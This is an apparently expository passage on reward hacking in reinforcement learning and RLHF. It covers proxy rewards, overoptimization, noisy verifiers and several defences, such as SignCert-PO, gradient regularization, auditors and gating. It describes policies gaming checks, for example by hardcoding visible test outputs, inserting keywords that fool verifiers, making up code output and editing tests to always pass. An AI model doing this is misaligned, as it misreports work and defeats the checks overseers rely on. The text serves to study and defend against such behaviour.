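Going left has an intended advantage of −0.45. Under the gap alone, going left is worth 1.8 and going right is worth 0, with an average of 0.9, so going left has an advantage of +0.9. Adding the two gives a proxy advantage of +0.45. This sum holds only when all three advantages are computed for the same policy, because they change with the policy. It also fails if a program divides advantages by their standard deviation, because the gap changes the standard deviation.

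The policy gradient splits too. Let g be the gradient of the intended return and h the gradient of the gap's return. Training moves the parameters by α(g + h), so for a small step the intended return changes by about

α(‖g‖² + g · h)

The first term is never negative, but the second is negative when the gap pushes the policy away from the intended goal. Training makes the policy worse at that goal when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. This often happens late in training, because g shrinks as the policy runs out of real improvements to make, while h may stay large.

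Suppose readers rate a summary of x sentences at 10x − x², and a reward model scores it at that rating plus a bonus of 4 points per sentence. As the policy lengthens its summaries from one sentence to five, the readers' rating rises from 9 to 25 and the reward model's score from 13 to 45. From five sentences to seven, the score rises to 49, but the rating falls to 21. At six sentences, the rating has a slope of −2 and the bonus has a slope of +4, so the score is still rising. Training settles at seven sentences, where the rating's slope reaches −4 and cancels the slope of the bonus.

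### Hackable rewards and safe shaping

Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition of this kind of disagreement in 2022. As Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, restate it, a proxy reward R and a true reward R* are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

where J and J* are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

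A proxy can rank every outcome correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three rooms have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and proxy rewards of 1, 2.5 and 3. A policy that goes to the first room 45% of the time and the third room 55% of the time has an expected reward of 2.1 under both. Switching to a policy that always goes to the second room raises the expected proxy reward to 2.5 but lowers the expected true reward to 2. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both give the same ranking of policies or one gives every policy the same expected reward.

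Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, so knowing that a proxy is hackable does little to predict whether training will do harm. In the three-room case, the policy that maximises the proxy always goes to the third room, which is also the best choice under the true reward. Li and colleagues add a stricter condition, that some policy with a lower proxy reward must earn more true reward than the policy that maximises the proxy. The two-room case meets this condition.

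Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step without changing the ranking of policies. As long as Φ is 0 once the episode has ended, all the added terms cancel in the discounted return except −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state s₀, so every policy's expected return falls by the same amount, the expected value of Φ(s₀). The advantages do not change either, because shaping lowers Q^π(s, a) and V^π(s) by the same Φ(s).

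If Φ is 2 for the left room and 0 elsewhere, the agent gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on entering the left room. It loses 2 on leaving, which is 1.8 when discounted to the start. The two cancel, so going left is still worth 3.6. The faulty reward in the two-room case adds the bonus but never subtracts it. A shaping program has the same fault if it skips the last deduction when the episode ends.

### Reward-model overoptimization and the KL penalty

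In language-model training, the best-known proxy is a reward model that developers train on pairs of responses. A person picks the better response in each pair, and training raises the probability the model assigns to that choice, σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the model's score for the chosen response, r₂ is its score for the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The scores are least reliable for responses unlike those in the pairs, and training the policy tends to produce such responses.

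Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled pairs of responses, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and a policy trained against each proxy. The gold model then scored the policy's responses. They measured the policy's movement by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is the reference policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

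R(d) = d(a − b log d)

with constants a and b fitted to each proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and is back at its starting level at about 55. When the policy instead generated many responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the curve was d(a − bd).

The usual defence is a KL penalty, which subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward. For a single choice, the best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). In the two-room case with the faulty reward and a 50–50 reference, the penalty holds the probability of going left to 73% at β = 0.9 and to 52.5% at β = 9. The penalty limits how far the policy moves whether the move is good or bad, so if the reward were correct, the same values of β would hold the probability of choosing the better room to the same percentages.

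Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the KL penalty raised a policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve its gold score. The penalty worked much like stopping training earlier. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the penalty also slows training, and that some developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

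Better optimization can make the problem worse. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2022 that more capable agents, such as those with larger networks or more training, often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. Sometimes the true reward dropped sharply past a certain level of capability. In the summary example, an agent limited to five sentences would never reach the harmful range.

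### SignCert-PO: discounting advantages that could easily flip

A more selective defence would restrain the policy only where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, SignCert-PO, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The sign of a response's advantage sets the direction of its update, so they ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip that sign.

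Most reward models turn a response into a list of numbers, its features f, and compute the score as a weighted sum, r = w · f plus a constant. When a program compares each response with its group's mean, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantage is

Aⱼ = w · (fⱼ − f̄)

where f̄ is the group's average feature list. Changing the weights by a vector of length ε changes this advantage by at most ε‖fⱼ − f̄‖. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

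Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖fⱼ − f̄‖

which Ono and colleagues call the certified sign-preservation radius. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ. This gives the worst value that the advantage could take if the weights were off by up to ε.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of +0.6, one at a feature distance of 2 from the group's average and the other at 6. Their radii are 0.3 and 0.1. With ε = 0.15, the first advantage shrinks to +0.3 and the second becomes −0.3.

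The method can therefore reverse updates as well as weaken them. Ono and colleagues set ε so that a chosen fraction of each batch has a radius below it, and they let the multiplier go negative. In their best runs with the smallest model, that fraction was 0.4, so training pushed 40% of responses in the direction opposite to the reward model's signal. The adjusted advantage also changes abruptly when the original advantage crosses zero. At a feature distance of 2 and ε = 0.15, an advantage of +0.01 becomes −0.29, and −0.01 becomes +0.29.

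A choice among eight actions, each with six features, illustrates the method. The proxy and the true reward both give each of the first three features a weight of 1. The proxy gives each of the other three a weight of 0.4, while the true reward gives each −0.1. Three actions are good and three are bad under both rewards, and these six actions use only the first three features. The remaining two actions use only the other three features, and they have the highest proxy advantages although their true advantages are negative.

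Starting from equal action probabilities, Dr. GRPO converged on the last two actions and the true reward collapsed. Even at the best of 20 strengths, a penalty based on one worst-case reward for all actions helped only somewhat and was too conservative. SignCert-PO achieved the highest true reward.

This constructed example favours SignCert-PO. The radius equals ‖w‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between the weights and the response's deviation from the average, so it is small for responses that gain their score through lightly weighted features. An action that relies on features with a weight of 0.4 needs them to be 2.5 times as large to earn the same proxy reward as a good action, which makes it an outlier with a small radius. If the proxy had mistakenly given the last three features a weight of 1 as well, the two exploiting actions would have had about the same radii as the good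 ones. SignCert-PO detects scores that depend on fragile details of the reward model, so it can miss a large error that the reward model has learned firmly.

It also cannot help in the two-room case. In a group with one response of each kind, the two advantages are equal and opposite, and so are the deviations from the average, so both responses get the same radius and multiplier.

### Results with language models

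Ono and colleagues used the gold-model design to train models to summarise Reddit posts (TL;DR) and to follow instructions (AlpacaFarm). The proxy had the same size as the policy. They compared SignCert-PO with four methods:

- **Dr. GRPO**, with a KL penalty.
- **Ensemble**, which trains three reward models and lowers the reward where they disagree.
- **BSPO**, which keeps the policy close to behaviour that the data support.
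- **AdvPO**, which lowers the reward according to an uncertainty estimate that it computes from the reward model's training data.

The table shows how often, in percent, the gold model preferred the trained model's response to the reference response.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
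| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO led in five of the six columns and took almost no extra time per step. Its largest lead over Dr. GRPO, 39 points with Pythia 1B, depends on when training stops. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8 and then declined, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1, so stopping each at its peak would have reduced the lead to about 6 points. With Qwen2.5 3B on TL;DR, the difference between the two methods was smaller than the variation between Dr. GRPO's runs.

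The choice of settings also matters. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts, but a developer with such a scorer could train on it instead. Increasing the fraction of reversed signs from 0.1 to 0.4 raised SignCert-PO's score from 20.3 to 60.0 for Pythia 1B but lowered it from 66.0 to 60.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. An independent judge from another model family, Gemma-3-27B, gave lower win rates for Pythia 1B but ranked the methods in the same order.

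### Do flipped signs cause reward hacking?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states as an assumption that flipped advantage signs often cause reward hacking. In a simple case, harm does require at least one wrong sign. Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each response and takes small, exact gradient steps. Training on the proxy changes response i's logit by απᵢAᵢ_proxy, and the intended return then changes by

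α Σᵢ πᵢ² Aᵢ_intended Aᵢ_proxy

If every proxy advantage has the correct sign, no term in this sum is negative, so the step cannot lower the intended return.

In a neural network, responses share parameters, so errors in the size of the advantages can do harm on their own. Suppose a policy writes a long, medium or short response with equal probability, and one parameter controls length. The score for that parameter is +1 for the long response, 0 for the medium and −1 for the short.

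| Response | Intended advantage | Proxy advantage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Medium | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Short | +3 | +1 | −1 |

The gradient for the intended goal is (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3, which shortens responses, while the gradient for the proxy reward is (3 − 1)/3 = +2/3, which lengthens them.

A large error in one response's score can also flip the signs of other responses' advantages by shifting the group mean, as Ono and colleagues acknowledge. If four responses deserve rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the first two have positive advantages. If the reward model scores the last one at 10, the mean rises to 4, and all three better responses get negative advantages. The one exaggerated score harms the policy by flipping the signs of the first two advantages.

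The measurements from training are consistent with the assumption but do not establish it. With Pythia 1B, the share of responses whose advantage had the wrong sign grew under Dr. GRPO and stayed much lower under SignCert-PO. But sign errors could also result from hacking, because the reward model is less accurate once the policy has moved toward unusual responses.

Other results do not fit a simple causal account. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the strongest setting of SignCert-PO raised the reward model's average accuracy during training from 65.8% to 71.7%, yet the win rate fell from 66.9 to 53.6. A more accurate reward model helps little if the method keeps the policy from improving. With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the gold reward collapsed under both methods. Ono and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B's reward model on 20 times as much preference data, which made it overfit. In a single run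 of each, Dr. GRPO then scored 64.1, while SignCert-PO scored at most 56.1 at any setting.

In an ablation with Pythia 1B, a version of SignCert-PO that used only the size of the advantage and ignored feature distance scored 54.3. Dr. GRPO scored 21.0 and the full method scored 60.0, so this version kept 85% of the improvement. In the full method, the responses with the lowest weights were also mostly those with advantages near zero. The eight-action example had the opposite pattern, because its exploiting actions had the largest proxy advantages. With real language models, SignCert-PO therefore seems to help mainly by lowering the weight of responses with near-zero advantages, and less by detecting high-scoring exploits.

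### What other defences assume

Any defence against errors in a proxy reward needs information beyond the proxy's score, because the score alone cannot show where the proxy is wrong. The 2026 methods differ in what they assume about these errors.

**Errors are sharp.** Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, so a narrow peak in the proxy is probably an error. Their method, gradient regularization, maximises

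J − c‖∇J‖²

where c sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training toward regions where small changes in the parameters make little difference to the reward. The program estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, taking a small trial step and computing it again.

Their proof links sharp peaks to reward-model error. If the proxy's scores for two similar responses differ by more than K, while the true rewards can differ by at most D, the proxy's predicted odds that a person would prefer one to the other are wrong. With K = 2 and D = 0.5, the predicted odds are at least 88 to 12, while the true odds are at most 62 to 38. The more often the policy produces such pairs, the higher the proxy's error must be.

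The proof covers continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and it needs a measure of distance between responses, which is hard to define for text. Ackermann and colleagues also point out that the proof does not rule out convergence to a broad region where the proxy is wrong. The two-room error is an example. The gradient is equally long whether the agent goes left 30% or 70% of the time, so the penalty does not favour the better room. In their language-model experiments, gradient regularization did better than a KL penalty whether the reward came from a reward model, rules or a language-model judge. In one run with a judge, the gradient grew longer just as the true reward collapsed.

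**The proxy is roughly right on familiar behaviour.** Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere they may differ without limit. The method trains the policy against the worst true reward that fits this assumption. With both rewards rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the improvement in true reward is at least

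r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

where m is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how much its visits differ from the reference policy's. With r = 0.6 and m = 1, the guaranteed improvement is about +0.03 if χ² is 1.5, and −1 if χ² is 5. The same proxy gain counts as progress only if the policy achieves it by familiar behaviour.

A proxy can correlate highly with the intended reward and still rank options wrongly. In the two-room case under the 50–50 policy, the correlation is about 0.96 because both rewards are 0 in the starting state and about 5 in the rooms. With r set to 0.96, the penalty for leaving the 50–50 policy outweighs the proxy gain, so the method would keep that policy, avoiding the harm but also missing the improvement.

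The tests covered traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control, a tomato-watering game and language-model training. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded the cars' speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. The method had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises χ² directly, and was competitive on true reward. But the worst cases come from the same assumption used in training. Nobody has a principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown, and the best values in the search ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A second version also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

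**Exploits leave traces inside the reward model.** In Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, one language model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A classifier, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal features and learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from responses that people preferred. The Hacker also earns reward for escaping detection, so both improve. Afterwards, a new policy trains on

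R_gated = R × p^k

where R is the reward model's score, p is the Auditor's estimate that the response is genuine and k sets the severity.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting visible tests instead of solving the programming problem.

| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Gaming (%) | Problems solved (%) |
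|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| PPO with Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The Auditor removed most of the added sycophancy with little loss of helpfulness, but gaming stayed well above its starting level. Because the Auditor stops learning in the second stage, the method depends on the Hacker finding the kinds of exploits that the new policy would find. The formula can also favor exploits when scores are negative. Preference training determines only the differences between scores, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If an honest response scores −2 with p = 0.9 and an exploit scores −1 with p = 0.1, then with k = 1 their gated rewards are −1.8 and −0.1, which widens the exploit's lead. Shifting the scores so that they are positive can avoid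 this.

**One part of the reward is trustworthy.** Developers often add rewards together, such as one for a correct answer and one for brevity. Li and colleagues use a three-action model to show how a policy can come to favor the easier reward. The first action gives a correct answer 91% of the time and a brief one 10% of the time. The second is always brief and is correct 10% of the time. The third earns nothing. The second action has the higher average of the two rewards, at 0.55 compared with 0.505 for the first. But if the developers' true reward is 90% correctness and 10% brevity, the first action is worth 0.83 and the second only 0.19.

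Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 45%, 5% and 50%. At first, both useful actions are better than the average. The correct one gains most of the probability because the policy samples it more often, and the true reward rises. Once the useless action has nearly disappeared, the average is close to 0.505, so only the brief action has a clearly positive advantage. It gradually takes over, and the true reward falls toward 0.19.

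Their remedy, trust-anchored gating, rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. In their experiments, a wrong answer received a reward of 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a reward for answers under 200 tokens. "Solved" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

| Reward | Solved | Average length in tokens |
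|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 58.1% | 175 |

The small weight on brevity did not help because GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and only one is short, that answer gets the same advantage whether the reward for brevity is 0.1 or 1.

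To choose which reward to trust, the method trains briefly on each one alone and picks the one that moves the policy least per token. This test selected the correctness reward in every setting Li and colleagues tried, though they caution that a small movement does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. If the chosen reward is faulty, the gate preserves the fault. The method would solve the two-room case only if the program recorded the extra 2 as a separate reward.

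### Updating the reward model during training

Developers can also correct the reward by collecting new judgements on the policy's current responses and retraining the reward model. Ono and colleagues tested a related method, retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses three times over 300,000 samples. With Pythia 1B, this raised Dr. GRPO's win rate from 21.0 to 57.6, close to SignCert-PO's 60.0. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3, although the runs with retraining used one random seed each. Beigi and colleagues retrained a reward model on their Hacker's exploits, which reduced gaming on Llama-3.1-8B from 56.9% to 32.3%, compared with 18.4% for the Auditor.

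Correcting the reward leaves the critic out of date. Suppose the designers remove the extra 2 from the left room after the critic has learned the faulty reward. The critic still estimates the rooms at 6 and 5, so the one-step advantages are still +0.45 and −0.45, and the policy continues to move left. The remaining error is in the critic, so experience can correct it. With λ = 1, the expected gradient changes to the correct −0.225 at once. Methods that use a group mean also respond at once because they have no critic to retrain.

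Hu, Chen and Huang (2025), in *Finite-time Convergence Analysis of Actor-Critic with Evolving Reward*, work out how fast a reward can change while actor and critic still converge. Let F be the average squared change in the reward's parameters per step, over the second half of T steps. Their bounds on the actor's squared gradient and the critic's squared error include the terms

1/√T + F√T

up to constants, plus the linear critic's remaining error. F therefore has to shrink faster than 1/√T for the changing reward to add no lasting error, and as fast as 1/T to keep the speed of learning with a fixed reward. Gradient updates to the reward meet the second condition if their size is limited and their learning rate falls as quickly as those of the actor and the critic.

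Occasional and endless retraining affect the bound differently. One change of size 1 in the second half of training gives F = 2/T, which is small enough. A change of size 1 every 100 steps keeps F at 0.01 however long training lasts, so F√T grows from 1 at 10,000 steps to 10 at a million. The theorem assumes a linear critic and enough exploration. It covers only how well the actor and critic follow the current reward, and it holds whether the updates move that reward closer to the intended goal or further from it.

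## When the policy exploits tests and graders

A verifier's reward is only a proxy for correct work, although it looks safer than a learned reward model because it checks an answer instead of predicting how much people would like it. A math checker only compares the final answer with a stored one, and a code checker only runs a program on some inputs. Training makes the policy produce more of whatever these checkers accept.

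*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in language-model training. Checkers that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In one audit, four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. Code tests more often err by accepting wrong programs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a verifier that runs only the visible tests or relies on printed output can reward code that does not do the task. Even a formal proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

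### Random marking errors

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the verifier as a marker that makes random mistakes. Let r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the reward that the verifier gives. The false-positive rate p is the probability that a wrong answer passes, and the false-negative rate q is the probability that a correct answer fails. A wrong answer then earns p on average and a correct one earns 1 − q. One formula covers both cases:

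E[r | r*] = p + (1 − p − q) r*

If p and q are the same for every answer, averaging over the policy's answers gives the same relation between the expected returns. The constant p does not depend on the policy, so it has no gradient:

∇J_marked = (1 − p − q) ∇J_correct

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 70% of its length. It vanishes when p + q = 1 and reverses when p + q is greater than 1.

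A critic trained on these marks would shrink the advantages in the same way. In the earlier example, a wrong minus sign lowered the chance of a correct solution from 0.6 to 0.2. The expected mark falls from 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52 to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the advantage is −0.28 instead of −0.4.

The table applies the formula to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected. The third verifier's rates come from tests with artificially corrupted wrong answers.

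| Verifier | p | q | 1 − p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of math problems | 0 | 0.104 | 0.896 |
| Language-model verifier on MATH-500 | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.502 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.588 |

Marking errors also change the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the combined effect. For large groups with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the signal falls to about 70% of its error-free size when the model solves half its attempts, but to about 23% when it solves 1% of them. Random errors therefore remove most of the extra weight that GRPO gives to very hard questions.

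Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the formula in *Rate or Fate?* by adding errors to the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to write Python programs. Accuracy on new problems rose when 1 − p − q was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory predicts that any positive value eventually leads to the same accuracy as perfect marking, only more slowly. But in runs where 1 − p − q was 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% with mostly false negatives and 14.6% with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of the gap between the two error types. For a model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts, the standard deviation is 0.34 with p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, but 0.48 with the rates swapped, so the same signal is about 1.4 times as strong in the first case.

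El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, in GRPO, a KL penalty can make the loss permanent, because the errors weaken the reward but not the penalty. In one example, the policy chooses between a right and a wrong answer, the reference policy picks each half the time, rewards are not divided by their standard deviation, and β = 0.5. Without errors, the best policy is right 88% of the time. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, it is right only 80% of the time, however long training lasts.

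Models also differ in how much random error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using PPO with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions. Its score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed just 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

### Correcting for known error rates

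If developers know p and q, they can invert the formula and replace each reward with (r − p)/(1 − p − q). With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14, which gives the correct reward on average. This correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it exactly.

Cai and colleagues also propose a correction that needs only q. In their test with real verifiers, they kept a running estimate of q by having a small language model recheck a sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GRPO, average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 41.1% with the rule-based checker and 43.1% with the correction. Using the small language model's verdicts directly as the reward gave 29.6%. The correction assumes that errors do not depend on the content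 of the answer, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue of real verifiers. The correction helped in a test where the error rate depended on the answer's format, but this does not establish that it would help against a trick that the policy can learn.

### Errors that turn the gradient

When the policy can cause an error by its choice of answer, p is no longer constant, so its gradient is no longer zero. For example, suppose honest attempts at a programming problem are correct 30% of the time and the verifier grades them all correctly. A trick, such as returning the expected outputs for the visible tests, is never correct but always passes. The policy uses it in 1% of attempts.

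The average reward is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.307, so the advantage is +0.693 for the trick and −0.007 for an honest attempt. Only 1.4% of wrong answers pass initially, so 1 − p − q is 0.986, better than for any verifier in the table. But the gradient raises the trick's probability, and as the policy uses it more, the false-positive rate rises toward 100%. The error rate that developers measure before training can therefore fail to predict the rate during training. The verifier's reward is hackable as defined in the previous section.

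A policy can also exploit parts of the reward other than the correctness check. When Li and colleagues added a reward for speed to the reward for correct programs, some models learned to write programs that exited immediately without solving the problem.

### One pass in sixteen attempts

GRPO reacts most strongly to a trick when the problem is too hard to solve honestly. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, one passes by a trick and the other 15 fail. The mean reward is 1/16 = 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16) ≈ 0.242. The advantages are

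(1 − 0.0625)/0.242 ≈ +3.87 for the trick

(0 − 0.0625)/0.242 ≈ −0.26 for each failure

Without the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the trick's advantage would be 0.94, about a quarter as large. With the division, an honest solution that was the only pass would also get +3.87, because the program computes the advantage from the reward alone. If eight other attempts had passed honestly, the trick's advantage would be 0.88, and if all 16 had passed, it would be zero.

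A rare trick can appear often in a large training run. If the model uses it once in 1,000 attempts, a batch with 16 attempts at each of 500 hard problems contains about eight examples. Even with clipping, if the trick depends on one token and that token's probability rises by 20% per batch, the trick goes from 1 in 1,000 attempts to about 1 in 2 after 34 batches.

### Why every token gets the credit

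Because GRPO has no critic to follow the chance of passing along the way, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, and the update adds up the tokens' scores:

Â[∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇log π(a_T | s_T)]

An attempt that passes the tests by a trick may contain sensible comments, correct code and one line that returns the expected outputs. If the attempt has an advantage of +3.87, the update makes all of them more likely.

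Some of this credit cancels within the group. If all 16 attempts have the same length and begin with the same token, that token's total weight is 3.87 − 15 × 0.258 = 0. After the passing attempt diverges from the others, its tokens follow text that no other attempt contains, so nothing offsets their positive weight. Across many problems, accidental details such as variable names differ between passing attempts, while the trick recurs and gains probability each time.

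An accurate critic would assign credit more precisely, but it would not protect against the trick. If the chance of passing is near 0 before the dishonest line and near 1 after it, a critic that predicts the verifier's reward gives that line nearly all of the positive advantage. Training with this critic could then reinforce the trick more directly than GRPO does.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

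*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added specific errors to a perfect verifier and measured what models learned. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract several decimal numbers, mainly with DAPO, which has no critic, for up to 500 steps. Without these errors, both models improved from about 20% correct to 90%.

| Error in the verifier | Outcome | What the models did |
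|---|---|---|
| Random passes or fails | Delay | Learned the task more slowly |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay | Dropped the format, then learned the task |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Longer delay | Qwen answered in Chinese; OLMo added repeated words that fooled the language detector |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Plateau | Settled for approximate answers |
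| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau | Added the word to mostly correct working |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse | Wrote code and made up its output |

False negatives did less lasting damage than false positives because the models could avoid them and still had to be right to earn the reward. When the verifier produced false positives by accepting approximate answers, the models no longer had to be right, and nearly every attempt passed by about step 50. The rewards within a group were then equal, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

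The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behavior. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give answers containing a pattern. If 20% of all answers are correct but only 5% of those containing the pattern are, the conditional advantage is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 before any division. Common patterns tended to cause a collapse when this value was negative and a plateau when it was positive. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% with "python" and 64.3% with "Certainly", compared with 85.6% without errors.

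Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage usually faded, unlike the trick in the one-in-sixteen example. This is probably because these models could already solve a fifth of the problems. Correct answers also passed and were more common than the rare pattern, so they gained probability faster. As they became more common, the pattern's advantage over them shrank. On problems the model cannot solve, there are no correct answers to compete with a trick.

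A verifier with a lower error rate sometimes did more harm. When the verifier accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct value, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo. This is likely because the one-sided error rewarded the models for consistently guessing too high or too low.

When a perfect verifier was used for one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. These experiments used one simple task and errors that the researchers chose, so they are more useful for explaining the possible outcomes than for predicting how often each occurs.

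### Weak tests that did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors that already existed in a set of tests. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and its extension MBPP+ has about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward and five used the extra tests.

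The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points better on new problems, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. The share of reward that went to wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training. About 48% of those programs contained real bugs, while the extra tests rejected many of the others for less clear reasons.

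These errors may have been hard to exploit because no single trick worked across problems. In the largest category of error, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang examined were different, and the untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for weak tests. Two other models also showed no growth in wrongly accepted programs. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or a longer run might find exploits that these did not.

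Zhang could also predict where the reward would be wrong. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how much reward wrong programs later received. Developers could use such a check to decide which tests to repair first.

### When the model can edit the test

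*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a task whose test it can edit. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes two files, one with the problem and its solution and one with the test, so it can solve the problem, change the target, or make the test always return "True", a trick that works on every problem. The reward depends on the test, while a separate check that is not used in training records whether the model solved the original problem.

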